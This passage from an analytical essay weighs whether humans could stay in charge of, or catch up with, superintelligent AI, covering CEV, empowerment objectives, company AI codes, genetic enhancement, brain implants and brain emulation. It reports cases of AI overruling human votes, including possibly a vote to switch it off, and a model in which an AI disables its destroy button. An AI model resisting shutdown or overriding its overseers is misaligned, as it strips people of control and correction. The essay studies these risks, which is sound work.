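Under the heading "Keep humankind ultimately in charge of its own destiny", Yudkowsky wrote that CEV seemed to contain an "intrinsic switchover to a direct voting system" for people who had grown enough to handle it. He thought this change would follow from the definition of CEV, so he didn't set a date or a test for it.

The AI gives some weight to what people decide now and some to what they would want if they were wiser. If they vote for something that would horrify their wiser selves, the AI may overrule them. As people learn more, they make fewer decisions of that kind, so the AI overrules them less often. Suppose people hold a thousand votes a year and the AI blocks the results of 200. Fifty years later, when people understand much more, it blocks two. The AI's goal is still the same, but people now settle nearly everything by voting.

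This has an advantage over the League of Nations' mandates, because people gain control one decision at a time without waiting for a guardian to declare them ready for everything. But the AI still judges their readiness a thousand times a year, by comparing each vote with its own prediction of what wiser people would want. Nobody else may be able to check that prediction. The two votes it still blocks could also be the important ones, such as a vote to switch it off.

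On Pettit's account, people don't become free just because the AI overrules them less often, since it keeps the power to overrule them more often later. Yudkowsky did allow for the AI to give up that power. If people's extrapolated wishes were against living under such a system, it would replace itself with something they preferred or shut down.

Votes could also match the AI's predictions without anyone becoming wiser, if people simply voted as it advised. Yudkowsky guessed that an AI that argued with people, or even showed them its reasoning, would hurt them. He wanted people to invent their own philosophies and the AI to "shut up and help". Such an AI might protect people's independence, but they would be unable to learn from its reasoning or find mistakes in it.

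### Whether the AI would have to make anyone wiser

One reader, Samantha Atkins, asked Yudkowsky why humanity shouldn't improve itself instead of accepting an AI as an alien "gift". He replied that he wanted CEV to be temporary and to give humanity "a breathing space to grow up". He guessed people would want emergency first aid from the AI, but wouldn't want it to do humanity's work for them.

He clearly hoped that people would grow, but his definition doesn't require it. To follow CEV, an AI has to predict what people would want if they were wiser, and it can do this without making anyone wiser. An accountant can work out what a client would choose if she understood tax law, and most clients are glad not to have to learn it. An AI could likewise consult its model of a wiser humanity indefinitely while actual people stayed as they were, and the switchover would never come. If the people in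 the model were content with this, the AI would be fully following its goal.

So the outcome depends on what the modeled people want. We have some reason to expect them to favor growth, because the AI would take into account people's present wish to be better than they are. The modeled people would also understand greater wisdom better than anyone alive today. If Bostrom is right that gifted people value their abilities for their own sake, the modeled people would probably want those abilities for the real people too.

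But a wiser self might conclude that growth would be bad for a particular person, as it might be for Mr. Bloggs, whose wife doesn't want him to become posthuman. Or it might prefer a very slow pace of growth, such as the eudaimonic rate Yudkowsky later recommended. He thought guessing what CEV would produce was fun but useless.

CEV could also lead an AI to impose growth. Yudkowsky asked what would happen if an AI gave each infant whatever the infant's extrapolated mind would want. He feared that infants would become strange "super-infants" and never human adults, because the idea that a baby should grow up comes from its genes and parents, not from its own psychology at six months. He suggested that humanity might instead define a range of acceptable starting minds and require any mind outside it to grow into one of them. A six-year-old, for instance, would have to become an eighteen-year-old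 before deciding what to do next.

Most people would accept that for six-year-olds. But if people's wiser selves set the minimum above the present adult level, every adult alive would be in the six-year-old's position. Yudkowsky was sure that even a very good future would include something that would horrify people today, such as that everyone might be uploaded "whether they like it or not". An AI could therefore be faithful to CEV whether it withheld growth, offered it or forced it on people.

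### When people's wiser selves disagree

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the idea, presents CEV as the ideal goal for a superintelligence, but only if its builders are extremely confident that they can give it such a complicated goal. It considers CEV a bad choice for a first attempt, because the AI would act on its own with an open-ended mission, and even a phrase like "know more" is hard to define precisely. If human-level AI is twenty years away or less, the account recommends first building one that carries out a limited task, just enough to remove the immediate danger. CEV might then be the goal of the second AI. People would have some time to grow by their own efforts before any AI had the job of deciding what their wiser selves would want.

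The modeled people might also disagree. Nearly everyone would want an AI to stop a rival machine from turning them into paperclips, but they wouldn't all want the same pizza toppings. On Arbital's account, the AI should stop the rival machine and let people choose their own toppings. If the AI found no agreement about anything, its builders would probably have defined "volition" badly.

People's wishes about growth may instead vary, as their tastes in pizza toppings do. In that case the AI shouldn't enhance everyone, but it could help those who wanted to grow and leave the others alone. This works less well if the two groups affect each other. A small number of people who care strongly about animals might be enough to stop an AI from allowing cruelty that few others want very much. Similarly, a small number who hated the idea of enhanced humans might be able to block enhancement for everyone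 if most people wanted it only mildly.

How the AI settles such conflicts matters a great deal. Bostrom proposed treating competing views as members of a parliament that bargain with one another. In his original version, if they fail to agree, one member chosen at random decides everything. In 2023, Yudkowsky added a note to the account about an objection from Thomas Cederborg. Suppose 1 percent of the members want to create a hell for everyone else, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If all the others would create heaven, the lottery is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 to them. That is slightly worse than nothing, so they would give up their whole future to avoid it. A similar threat could force them to give up growth. Yudkowsky agreed that this ruled out the lottery, and added that anyone who might overlook the problem, possibly including himself, wasn't reliable enough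 to build CEV.

### Aiming at what people can do

An AI could value people's abilities directly, without predicting what wiser people would want. In 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv defined "empowerment" as the amount of information an agent's actions can carry into the future state of its world. Someone who can reliably bring about any one of eight outcomes has three bits of empowerment, because 2³ = 8, and someone who can't change anything has zero.

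Later researchers designed AI assistants that try to increase a person's empowerment. Empowerment is hard to calculate, so Du and colleagues (2020) estimated it from how much the results vary when someone acts at random, and Myers and colleagues (2024) trained a system to approximate it. Such an assistant would try to make sure that Fred could open either box, rather than guess which one he wanted.

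Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, developed a different measure, which roughly counts the goals a person could reach. For a person *h*, it is

$$W_h = \log_2 X_h, \quad \text{where } X_h = \sum_g V_h(g)^2$$

Here *V* is the probability that she would achieve goal *g* if she had it, given her own mistakes, other people's behavior and the AI's help. Squaring the probabilities favors reliable choices. If she can choose between two certain outcomes, *X* is 2 and she has one bit of power. If she can only choose between two coin tosses, she has a 1/2 chance of reaching whichever of the four outcomes she aims for, so *X* is 4 × 1/4 = 1 and she has zero bits.

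The AI combines everyone's power at a given moment into a score *U*, then tries to maximize the expected total over time:

$$U = -\left(\sum_h \frac{1}{X_h}\right)^{1.1}, \qquad \text{total} = \mathbb{E}\left[U_0 + 0.99\,U_1 + 0.99^2\,U_2 + \dots\right]$$

The score is always negative, and it rises toward zero as people gain power. Heitzig and Potham used the numbers 1.1 and 0.99 in their experiment. The first discourages the AI from sacrificing people's power at one time for more at another, and the second makes later power count slightly less. They also had the AI favor high-scoring actions without always taking the top-scoring one, in case the formula missed something important about power.

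Because the formula adds up 1/*X*, people with the least power count most. If Ana can reach 2 outcomes and Ben can reach 1,000, the sum is 0.501. Doubling the outcomes Ben can reach lowers the sum only to 0.5005, but doubling Ana's lowers it to 0.251. The AI would therefore do much more for people who had fallen behind than for a few pioneers who wanted to race ahead.

The AI would also have a reason to improve people's thinking. In this model, people make more mistakes when they face too many options, and the best number to offer is about e^β − 1, where β measures how rational someone is. This gives about 19 options if β is 3 and about 147 if β is 5. A more rational person can make good use of more options and so has more power. Heitzig and Potham expected the AI to teach people useful skills, but described this as an intuition and didn't derive it.

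In the experiment, a simulated human couldn't get past a locked door. A robot that didn't know where he wanted to go learned, in all five training runs, to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of his way. This is good evidence that an AI can help someone in a simple world without knowing his goal, but the human didn't learn to open doors. *V* includes the AI's help, so by that measure a man whose robot opens every door for him has as much power as a man with his own keys.

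Heitzig and Potham recognized that reducing this dependence would require an additional feature, and suggested making the AI assume a small chance that it would start acting at random or even trying to minimize people's power. It would then have a reason to prepare people to manage without it. For example, it might give the man the key, which he could still use if the robot broke down.

The formula doesn't include the AI's own power either, so people could become more powerful every year while falling further behind the AI. Heitzig and Potham warned that an AI might do research and share its findings, some of which only the AI could understand or use.

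In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) derived a revised measure of human power from explicit axioms. They analyzed a simple case in which one person relies on an AI that has a pause button and a destroy button. For most of the values they considered, the AI would disable the destroy button, because pressing it would permanently deprive the person of the AI's help. It would usually leave the pause button working, unless it expected the person to pause it too often or to lose too much while it was paused. An AI that valued only human power could therefore still prevent people from destroying it.

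One of the axioms also gives all possible goals equal weight. Mr. Bloggs's wish to stay as he is for his wife's sake would count no more than a wish to wear odd socks. If the AI predicted that he would refuse enhancement out of habit, it might raise its score by enhancing him anyway. An AI aimed at CEV could at least consider how much his marriage meant to him. Heitzig and Potham suggested a compromise in which the AI gradually learns what people actually want and gives those goals more weight.

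### What AI companies ask of their models

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses in training, describes in much plainer terms the values and behavior the company wants from its AI model Claude. It covers the models that the public uses now, which aren't stewards. Claude can let people rely on it in ways they "would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, so Claude can just supply it, but the situation is different if she has said she wants to improve her abilities. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of support.

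This resembles CEV on a small scale, since Claude has to consider what one person would want if she thought about it. It also makes growth depend on her wishes. Askell and colleagues mention "supporting a person's growth", along with honesty and encouraging genuine connection, as something people generally recognize as real care. But they don't treat growth as necessary for care, and Claude can still care about the woman who just wants her code.

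They also want Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives. If a user wants to fix a bug in a way that Claude thinks is wrong, Claude can say so but should then try to do it the user's way. Yudkowsky's advice for human friends was similar, because people are bad at predicting one another's deeper wishes and too fond of interfering. He made an exception for a genie that could grant Fred a fatal wish. He saw little moral difference between murdering Fred and giving him a genie that would warn him and then obey.

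Under Anthropic's document, Claude's highest priority is to avoid undermining appropriate human oversight of AI during the current period of development. If Anthropic really does ask it to pause, it should comply, even if it disagrees. Askell and colleagues explain that training is imperfect, so a model could have harmful values that people need to find and correct. Under CEV, by contrast, the AI overrules people when their decisions would horrify their wiser selves.

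Microsoft also emphasizes control. Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, had already promised a superintelligence "explicitly designed only to serve humanity", and in September 2026 the company published a draft of its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* for public consultation. The 37-page document is meant to keep humans in meaningful control of superintelligence and to guide the company's models from 2027 (Revell, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, 2026). Suleyman called it a constitution of sorts for those models in a Reuters interview (*Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026).

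A superintelligence that reliably followed such a code would never become a steward, so people would keep the power to make large decisions whether or not they grew. They would still have a practical reason to grow, because officials who couldn't understand what a superintelligence was doing might not really control it, even if they had formal authority over it.

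## Whether enhanced humans could catch up with AI that keeps improving

If officials got brain implants to help them understand a superintelligence, the AI might redesign itself several times before the implants worked. This moving-target argument is the main reason for thinking that people could never match the AI's abilities. Even if the argument is right, people could still become far more intelligent than they are now, but not fast enough to catch up.

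### A toy model

Suppose a woman and an AI start with equal ability. The AI's ability doubles every year, and hers, with the help of enhancement, doubles every five years. After *t* years, the ratio between them is

$$\frac{2^{t}}{2^{t/5}} = 2^{0.8t}$$

After ten years she is four times as able as she was, but the AI is 1,024 times as able as it was, so it is ahead by a factor of 256. After twenty years the factor is over 65,000.

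If the AI's ability instead levels off at 1,000 times that of a human today, she can catch up. The AI reaches that level in about ten years. She needs almost exactly ten doublings, which take about 50 years, and she may well still be alive then.

The AI could also stop improving on purpose. If it stops after three years, it is eight times as able as she was at the start. She reaches that level after fifteen years, so the AI has to wait twelve years for her. If it stops after ten years, it has to wait forty. Each year it keeps improving adds four years to the wait. If it only slowed to her pace, she wouldn't catch up, because the ratio between their abilities would stay the same.

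So people could catch up or fall too far behind to ever do so, depending on the growth rates, whether ability has a ceiling, and whether the AI holds itself back. The model also treats ability as a single number, which is a big simplification. Lewis (2026) pointed out in *General capability* that one degree Celsius is always the same increase in temperature, but nobody has a unit of AI capability that always means the same improvement. It isn't clear what it would mean for one mind to be 256 times as able as another, or how much a lead of that size would matter. A person might also match an AI at judging character but be much worse at mathematics.

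### How fast AI is improving

The best-known measurements of AI progress come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then work out how long a task can be before an AI fails at it half the time. They call that length the AI's time horizon. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons now double about every 3.6 months and that public models reach up to 27 hours. In March 2025, the best models reached about an hour.

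A doubling every 3.6 months is a tenfold increase every year, much faster than in the toy model. The pace has also increased. In January, METR (2026) estimated that the doubling time since 2023 was about 131 days, or a little over four months.

A 27-hour horizon describes how long the tasks take people, not how long an AI can work alone, and the AI usually finishes them much faster. The figures for particular models are also very uncertain. One of the method's designers, writing for METR (2026), stressed that the estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 had a range from under 2 hours to over 20. The doubling time is more reliable. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the blogger ErnestScribbler allowed for errors in the human completion times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent. A systematic error in those times could still change the horizons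 themselves by a factor of 2.3.

But a doubled time horizon isn't the same as doubled ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Horizons also vary between kinds of work. METR's designer reported that they were 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight, and only about two minutes for making coffee in a real kitchen.

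Progress on work that needs judgment is harder to see. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which AI models designed new evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful. Epoch AI, a research group, found that progress had sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and warned that other areas might not have sped up as much. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's chart with figures from inside two AI companies. At 80 percent success, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured on its own work and 41 times as long as Google's.

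Deciding what to do with Mercury is more like choosing a research direction than fixing a bug. METR's doubling time is therefore good evidence that people are quickly losing ground to AI in software, but much weaker evidence about the decisions they would most want to share.

### What genes could add

In 2014, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom estimated what parents could gain by creating several embryos through IVF and choosing the one with the highest genetically predicted intelligence. They calculated that, with a very good predictor, the best of ten embryos would average about 11.5 IQ points more than the others, and the best of a hundred about 19 more.

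*Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a cost-benefit analysis that extended their work with data from 2016 and 2017, put the upper limit for ten embryos at 9 points. It's easy to see roughly where this comes from. The highest of ten random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. Common genetic variants explain about a third of the variation in intelligence scores, and about half of that genetic variation occurs between siblings. IQ has a standard deviation of 15, so the expected gain is

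$$1.54 \times 15 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.33}{2}} \approx 9.4$$

Real predictors capture less of the variation than this. If one captured half as much, the gain would be between 6 and 7 points. In 2025, two American companies, Nucleus Genomics and Herasight, began openly selling predictions of embryos' intelligence. Companies can test their predictors on adult siblings, but the children whose parents used these services are too young for anyone to know how intelligent they will be as adults.

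Nine IQ points would move an average child to about the 73rd percentile. That is far less than a doubling of ability, and it happens once per generation. Shulman and Bostrom also considered repeating the selection. Scientists would turn stem cells from the best embryo into eggs and sperm, use them to make new embryos, and choose again. Ten rounds might in theory raise IQ by 130 points, though no test can measure an IQ of 230, and the effects of so many genetic variants might not simply add up.

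The biology isn't ready either. In 2025, a team at Oregon Health & Science University made human eggs from the nuclei of skin cells and fertilized them, but the resulting embryos had abnormal chromosomes.

Germline editing, which changes an embryo's DNA directly, could in principle add variants that neither parent has. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited the embryos of twin girls to try to disable one gene, and he later went to prison for it. Thousands of variants affect intelligence, each by a tiny amount, so a large gain would probably take hundreds of edits without a serious mistake. In a 2025 *Nature* paper, Peter Visscher and colleagues used a model to calculate that a small number of edits could greatly lower the risk of some common diseases, but intelligence would be a harder target.

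Even perfect editing would do nothing for adults, and the edited children would need time to grow up. If AI time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would double about 60 times before a baby born today turned eighteen. That pace is unlikely to last so long. But even if progress became ten times slower now, time horizons would still double six times over those eighteen years, a 64-fold increase.

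### Brain-computer links

An implant could help someone who is already an adult. In 2024 Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-implant company, reported that Noland Arbaugh, who is paralyzed below the shoulders, had controlled a computer cursor with his thoughts at 8 bits per second, the equivalent of eight yes-or-no choices. Neuralink's engineers reached about 10 bits per second with a mouse. In *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, users of Brainfingers, a headband that needs no surgery, managed less than half a bit per second, against about 5 or 6 with a mouse.

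This was a huge gain for Arbaugh, but it brought him close to a speed most people already have. Musk wants to go much further. He has said people can't keep up with AI partly because communicating through their fingers is too slow.

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, argued that the brain, not the fingers, limits how fast people communicate. An expert typist produces about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so she conveys about 10 bits per second. Rates for other activities are similar. One champion speedcuber studied a Rubik's cube for 5.5 seconds before solving it blindfolded, taking in about 12 bits per second. A few activities are faster, including reading, at 28 to 45 bits per second. But the light receptors in one eye can send more than a billion bits per second, so the eyes don't seem to be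 the bottleneck either. Zheng and Meister predicted that Musk would communicate through his implant at about 10 bits per second, so he "could just use a telephone".

Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, was a little more hopeful. All these measurements come from people using their natural bodies, so people might have a faster stream of thought that nobody has found a way to record. Still, Jiang expected each improvement in implants to bring a smaller gain, because a person has to form a thought and then confirm that she means it before a machine can send it as hers.

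Matt Angle, who runs the implant company Paradromics, accepts a figure of 10 to 50 bits per second for human thought but thinks high-capacity implants are worth building anyway. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, he argued that reading about the Grand Canyon is no substitute for seeing it. Angle has a financial interest in implants, but he's right that people care about more than how fast they make decisions. However, the richer experience he describes wouldn't help anyone catch up with an AI.

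Bits per second don't measure intelligence, either. A chess player who picks one of 32 legal moves conveys at most five bits, whether she is a beginner or the world champion. An implant could make her a much better player without making her faster, by improving her choice of moves. It would have to add something like extra working memory, or let her follow several lines of play at once. Zheng and Meister note that even grandmasters consider moves one at a time.

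Some early evidence suggests that devices can improve thinking itself. In 2018, Robert Hampson and colleagues recorded activity in the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, while epilepsy patients did a memory test. When they stimulated the same area with patterns based on those recordings, the patients' scores improved by about a third. But the patients had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons, and many already had memory problems, so the result doesn't show that an implant could take a healthy person beyond the normal human range.

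Merge Labs, a company co-founded by Sam Altman of OpenAI, hopes to build a much better brain-computer link. Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take* reports that the company has raised $252 million from OpenAI and other investors. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Merge plans to connect with neurons through molecules instead of electrodes and to use ultrasound, which should require less invasive surgery and carry more data. But if Zheng and Meister are right, carrying more data won't be enough for humans to catch up with AI.

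### The slowest part of a merged mind

Suppose such a link did work, and a powerful computer took over most of a woman's thinking. The biological part would still hold her back. In 1967, the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a job helps only as much as the rest of the job allows. If a fraction *b* of the work stays at biological speed and the computer does the rest *s* times faster, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

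$$\frac{1}{b + \frac{1-b}{s}}$$

If an enhanced human has to do a tenth of the work with her own brain, a computer can make her at most ten times as fast. In a job that used to take ten hours, she still spends one hour thinking. If the computer does the other nine hours' work ten times faster, the job takes 1 hour and 54 minutes, so she is about five times as fast as before. If the computer is a thousand times faster, the job takes just over an hour. Even an infinitely fast computer can't reduce the total below the hour she spends thinking.

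To become a thousand times faster, a person could do at most a thousandth of the work with her own brain, so it would be unclear how much of the thinking was still hers. Running her whole mind on a computer would remove the biological part, but that raises other problems.

Amdahl's law limits how fast an architect can finish a job with a faster computer, but not how well she does it. If she spends one day in ten judging designs, she could use the faster computer to examine a million designs instead of finishing early. The law also assumes that the computer can't work while she thinks. It might leave only the most important choices to her and carry on with everything else. She could achieve much more that way, but she would be directing the computer rather than matching its abilities.

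### Whether AI will stop getting better

AI can't keep improving forever, but the physical limits on computation are so high that it could still pull far ahead of humans. In *Computational capacity of the universe*, the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated that the universe can have performed no more than 10¹²⁰ basic operations since it began. By common estimates, a human brain performs something like 10¹⁵ operations a second.

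AI progress might slow down much sooner if researchers ran out of easy improvements, or of computers to test new ideas on. There is little sign of this so far. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was doing some of the research. The plausible range was 1.3 to 3 times as fast. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Outsiders can't check the assessment very well, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

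Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, pointed out that if the acceleration is self-reinforcing, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, was less sure. He thought the doubled pace ruled out the strongest claims that a shortage of computing power would cancel out the benefit of extra research labor, but that the shortage might or might not slow progress later.

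People can do some tasks as well as any AI could. No AI can beat a careful ten-year-old at tic-tac-toe, because a player who makes no mistakes can always force a draw. Some large decisions about civilization could be somewhat similar. Once people understood the consequences of taking Mercury apart, their remaining disagreement might be mostly about values, and a more intelligent mind might have little to add. They could then match the AI on that decision while remaining far behind it in general. For other decisions, such as how to defend against a hostile superintelligence, there is probably much more room for greater intelligence to help.

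### Whether AI could speed up enhancement

AI could help people design their enhancements. OpenAI wrote in *Investing in Merge Labs* that it expects AI to accelerate Merge's research, and a superintelligence could presumably do much more. In the toy model, if that help cut the human doubling time from five years to one, the gap would stop growing, but people would have to improve faster than the AI to close it.

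Enhanced humans might catch up with an AI that keeps improving if they could copy improvements the AI had to discover for itself. A student can learn calculus in a year, although mathematicians took centuries to develop it. But a brain isn't built like a computer, so a better way of organizing the AI's memory might be useless to someone whose memories are stored in the connections between neurons.

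Some delays would also be hard to remove, however clever the designer. Children take years to grow up. If an implant might cause dementia after twenty years, the surest way to find out is to wait twenty years, though a very accurate simulation of the brain might shorten the wait. A superintelligence could easily have thousands of promising designs but good reason to call only a few of them safe.

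### An AI that waits

An aligned AI wouldn't have to improve itself as fast as it can, although the moving-target argument usually depends on the assumption that it will. It could stop if people cared more about catching up than about what a more capable AI could do for them. The limits that OpenAI's leaders have proposed would work similarly, except that AI companies would do the stopping.

While the AI waited for humans to catch up, people would die of diseases that a more capable AI might cure. It could prevent some of these deaths by building specialized tools, such as a system that only designs drugs, without making itself more capable in general. An AI that stopped improving might also fall behind rivals that refused to wait, unless it was a steward strong enough to prevent rivals.

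How long the AI had to wait for people to catch up would depend on what they wanted. They might be satisfied once they could follow its reasoning and find its mistakes, which would probably take much less time than matching it at everything. In the toy model, the wait is also much shorter if the AI stops early, so it would be best to ask it to stop before it got very far ahead.

If a steward with no rival told people that they could never catch up, its claim would depend partly on its own plan to keep improving. People could reasonably ask why it planned to do so.

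### Evidence that could change the odds

The most useful measurements of AI progress would come from long, messy projects in which someone has to decide what is worth doing. If time horizons on this kind of work grew as quickly as they do in software, the moving-target argument would be much stronger. Checking whether progress continued after a company's supply of computers stopped growing would also test Davidson's worry about bottlenecks.

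A fair trial of brain-computer links would give healthy volunteers the same AI assistant with and without an implant, and have them work on problems they hadn't seen before. If they did no better with the implant than with a screen and keyboard, most of the benefit would come from the assistant, and there would be little reason to have the surgery. If they did much better, and kept some of the improvement when the assistant was off, enhancement might have a future. Evidence about embryo selection will come more slowly, because researchers will need to compare the selected children with their siblings as they grow up.

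Developers could also test whether an AI would wait. They could agree on a limit, let outside inspectors look for secret training runs, and see whether everyone kept to the limit for a few years. They could also check whether an AI that had the means to improve itself refrained from using them when asked, including when it believed nobody was watching.

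## Whether uploading could bring humans level with AI

If the biological part of a merged mind holds back the rest, people could try to do without it. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) thought they would probably have to. He listed four options for humans in a world with vastly superior AI: extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration. Extinction is plainly undesirable. Isolation would mean having little to do with the AIs, which he likened to a culture shutting itself off from progress elsewhere. Inferiority would mean living alongside them as lesser beings. He doubted that this could work when the AIs ran so much faster, and thought it might make human lives much less significant. That left integration, in which people become superintelligent themselves.

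Chalmers quickly dismissed the option of being inferior to AI, and anyone who would happily live in Banks's Culture could disagree. But his account of how to match an AI doesn't depend on that step. *Mind Uploading* (Chalmers 2014), an excerpt from the same paper, says that people who wanted to match nonbiological systems would probably have to "dispense with our biological core entirely", because even an enhanced brain has a slow core with limited capacity. They could replace the brain gradually, or scan it, run the result on a computer, and then enhance that. His plan therefore requires enhancement as well as uploading. Researchers have made some progress toward copying the brains of very small animals, but almost none toward enhancing a copy.

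### How to emulate a brain

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom set out a plan for whole brain emulation in 2008, when it was mostly theory. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, reviewed what had happened since. The process goes roughly like this:

1. While the animal is alive, researchers record when its neurons fire and what makes them fire.
2. After it dies, they preserve the brain with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometers thick, and photograph each slice with an electron microscope.
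3. Software traces every neuron through the images and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which.
4. Researchers write equations for how each neuron responds to its inputs. They adjust numbers such as the strength of each connection until the model's activity matches the recordings.
5. They run the model with a real or simulated body, so that it has something to sense and something to move.

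Slicing destroys the brain, so with this method a person would have to die before becoming an upload. Whether the upload would still be that person is a separate problem.

Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish emulation from simulation, which only has to produce the right behavior. They imagine a language model trained on a woman's diary. It might imitate her style very well, but if a friend asked about a childhood memory she never wrote down, it would probably make something up. An emulation would find the memory, or find that it was missing, because it would work the way her brain did.

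### What researchers can do now

The main obstacle is a shortage of data. Zanichelli and colleagues found that nobody had recorded more than 90 percent of an animal's neurons at once in enough detail to pick out each time a neuron fired. These are the closest attempts, with neuron counts from the online summary of their work:

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
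| Roundworm | About 300 | All | About half |
| Larval zebrafish | About 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, tracing unfinished | About 80% of the brain |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 | All | Tens of thousands of neurons |
| Mouse | About 70 million | About 0.2% of the brain | About 1 million neurons |
| Human | About 86 billion | About 0.00007%, mostly unchecked | Tiny samples |

A wiring map may not be enough to emulate a brain. Scientists published the roundworm's connectome in 1986, but there is still no faithful emulation of it. Part of the reason, Schons wrote in *Building Brains on a Computer*, is that it is hard to tell which neuron is which in a crawling worm, because it swings its head nearly twice the head's width every second and bends into shapes that no current algorithm can follow.

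Human brains are too large for anyone to record the activity of every neuron in the foreseeable future. Researchers hope to learn from small animals how to predict a neuron's behavior from its shape and chemistry, then apply those rules to a preserved human brain. Nobody knows yet whether this will work, or which chemical details matter.

Wiring maps are progressing faster. The worm's map cost about $16,500 per neuron, and recent zebrafish projects have cost about $100. At that price, a human map would cost $8.6 trillion. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a short summary of the project, treats a mouse map as feasible at $1 billion and a human map at $100 billion, or about $14 per mouse neuron and $1.16 per human neuron. It projects a cost of about $1 per neuron by 2030, which would bring a human map just within budget.

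This projection may be too hopeful, because the neurons mapped cheaply so far have come from tiny animals. Schons put the cost of proofreading alone at about $1,000 for a rodent neuron. However, a tracing tool that Google released in 2025 cuts human proofreading by a factor of about 80, and Schons now thinks mapping a whole mouse brain could take five years and cost $100 million. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the field is small, with fewer than 500 people in the world working directly on brain emulation.

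### The simulated flies of 2026

In March 2026, the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a simulated fruit fly that walks toward food, stops to clean dust off itself, and then eats. The company claimed to have connected a complete emulation of a fly's brain to a virtual body, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*.

Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) gives a more modest description. The team connected published models of a fly's brain and body. When the virtual fly touches sugar, the program activates the brain model's taste neurons and calculates how activity spreads through the wiring. It then reads a handful of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body. Some of these make the fly turn and another sets its speed, but separate software, trained to imitate real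 flies, moves the legs. The program repeats this cycle every 15 milliseconds.

The model largely leaves out learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger. A real fly is less drawn to sugar after it has eaten, but the simulated fly's response doesn't depend on hunger. A human upload with the same limitations might answer a question sensibly, but it couldn't remember the conversation afterward or grow into anyone's equal.

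Other neuroscientists doubted that the fly's brain contributed much to its walking. Srinivas Turaga, who leads a research group at the Janelia Research Campus, told The Transmitter (*'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models*) that any random network connected to the body in this way might produce a walking fly. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) deliberately connected a roundworm's wiring to a fly's body and trained an artificial neural network to turn the worm's signals into leg movements. The result walked very much like a fly, although a worm's brain never evolved to control legs.

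Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering and a co-author of the 2025 report, conceded to The Transmitter that the company's fly was "not a full blown copy of a fly". The brain model Eon borrowed had already reproduced some feeding and grooming circuits without a body, so the worm experiment doesn't show that the fly's wiring is useless. But it shows that lifelike behavior is weak evidence of a faithful copy. This would matter even more for a human upload, because a model trained on someone's letters and videos might fool her family. A stricter test would be to ask both the upload and a version with scrambled wiring about things only she knew, and compare their answers.

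A better map came out in September. MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026) describes a map of 166,700 neurons that took the equivalent of 44 years of human labor, even though AI did much of the tracing. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* calls it the largest brain map to date. The map also includes the nerve cord, which Eon's model lacked, so researchers can follow a signal from the fly's eyes to its legs.

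Within days, people posted videos of the fly's brain playing the video game Beat Saber. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) explained that the player had been trained on a single song and made little use of what it saw. He stressed that "we have not uploaded flies". A connectome records how many connections one neuron has with another, but not exactly how strong they are, how long signals take to cross them, or how easily each neuron fires. Modelers have to guess these values or fit them to other data.

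The new map also suggests that an emulation could get 95 percent of someone's neurons right and still be quite unlike that person. Just under 5 percent of the neurons in the male brain are unique to males or differ from their female counterparts, yet males and females respond very differently to the same sights and smells.

### What an upload would gain

Suppose researchers solve these problems and upload Rosa, a civil engineer. Her new mind could be faster than her old one, and she could copy it, back it up and edit it.

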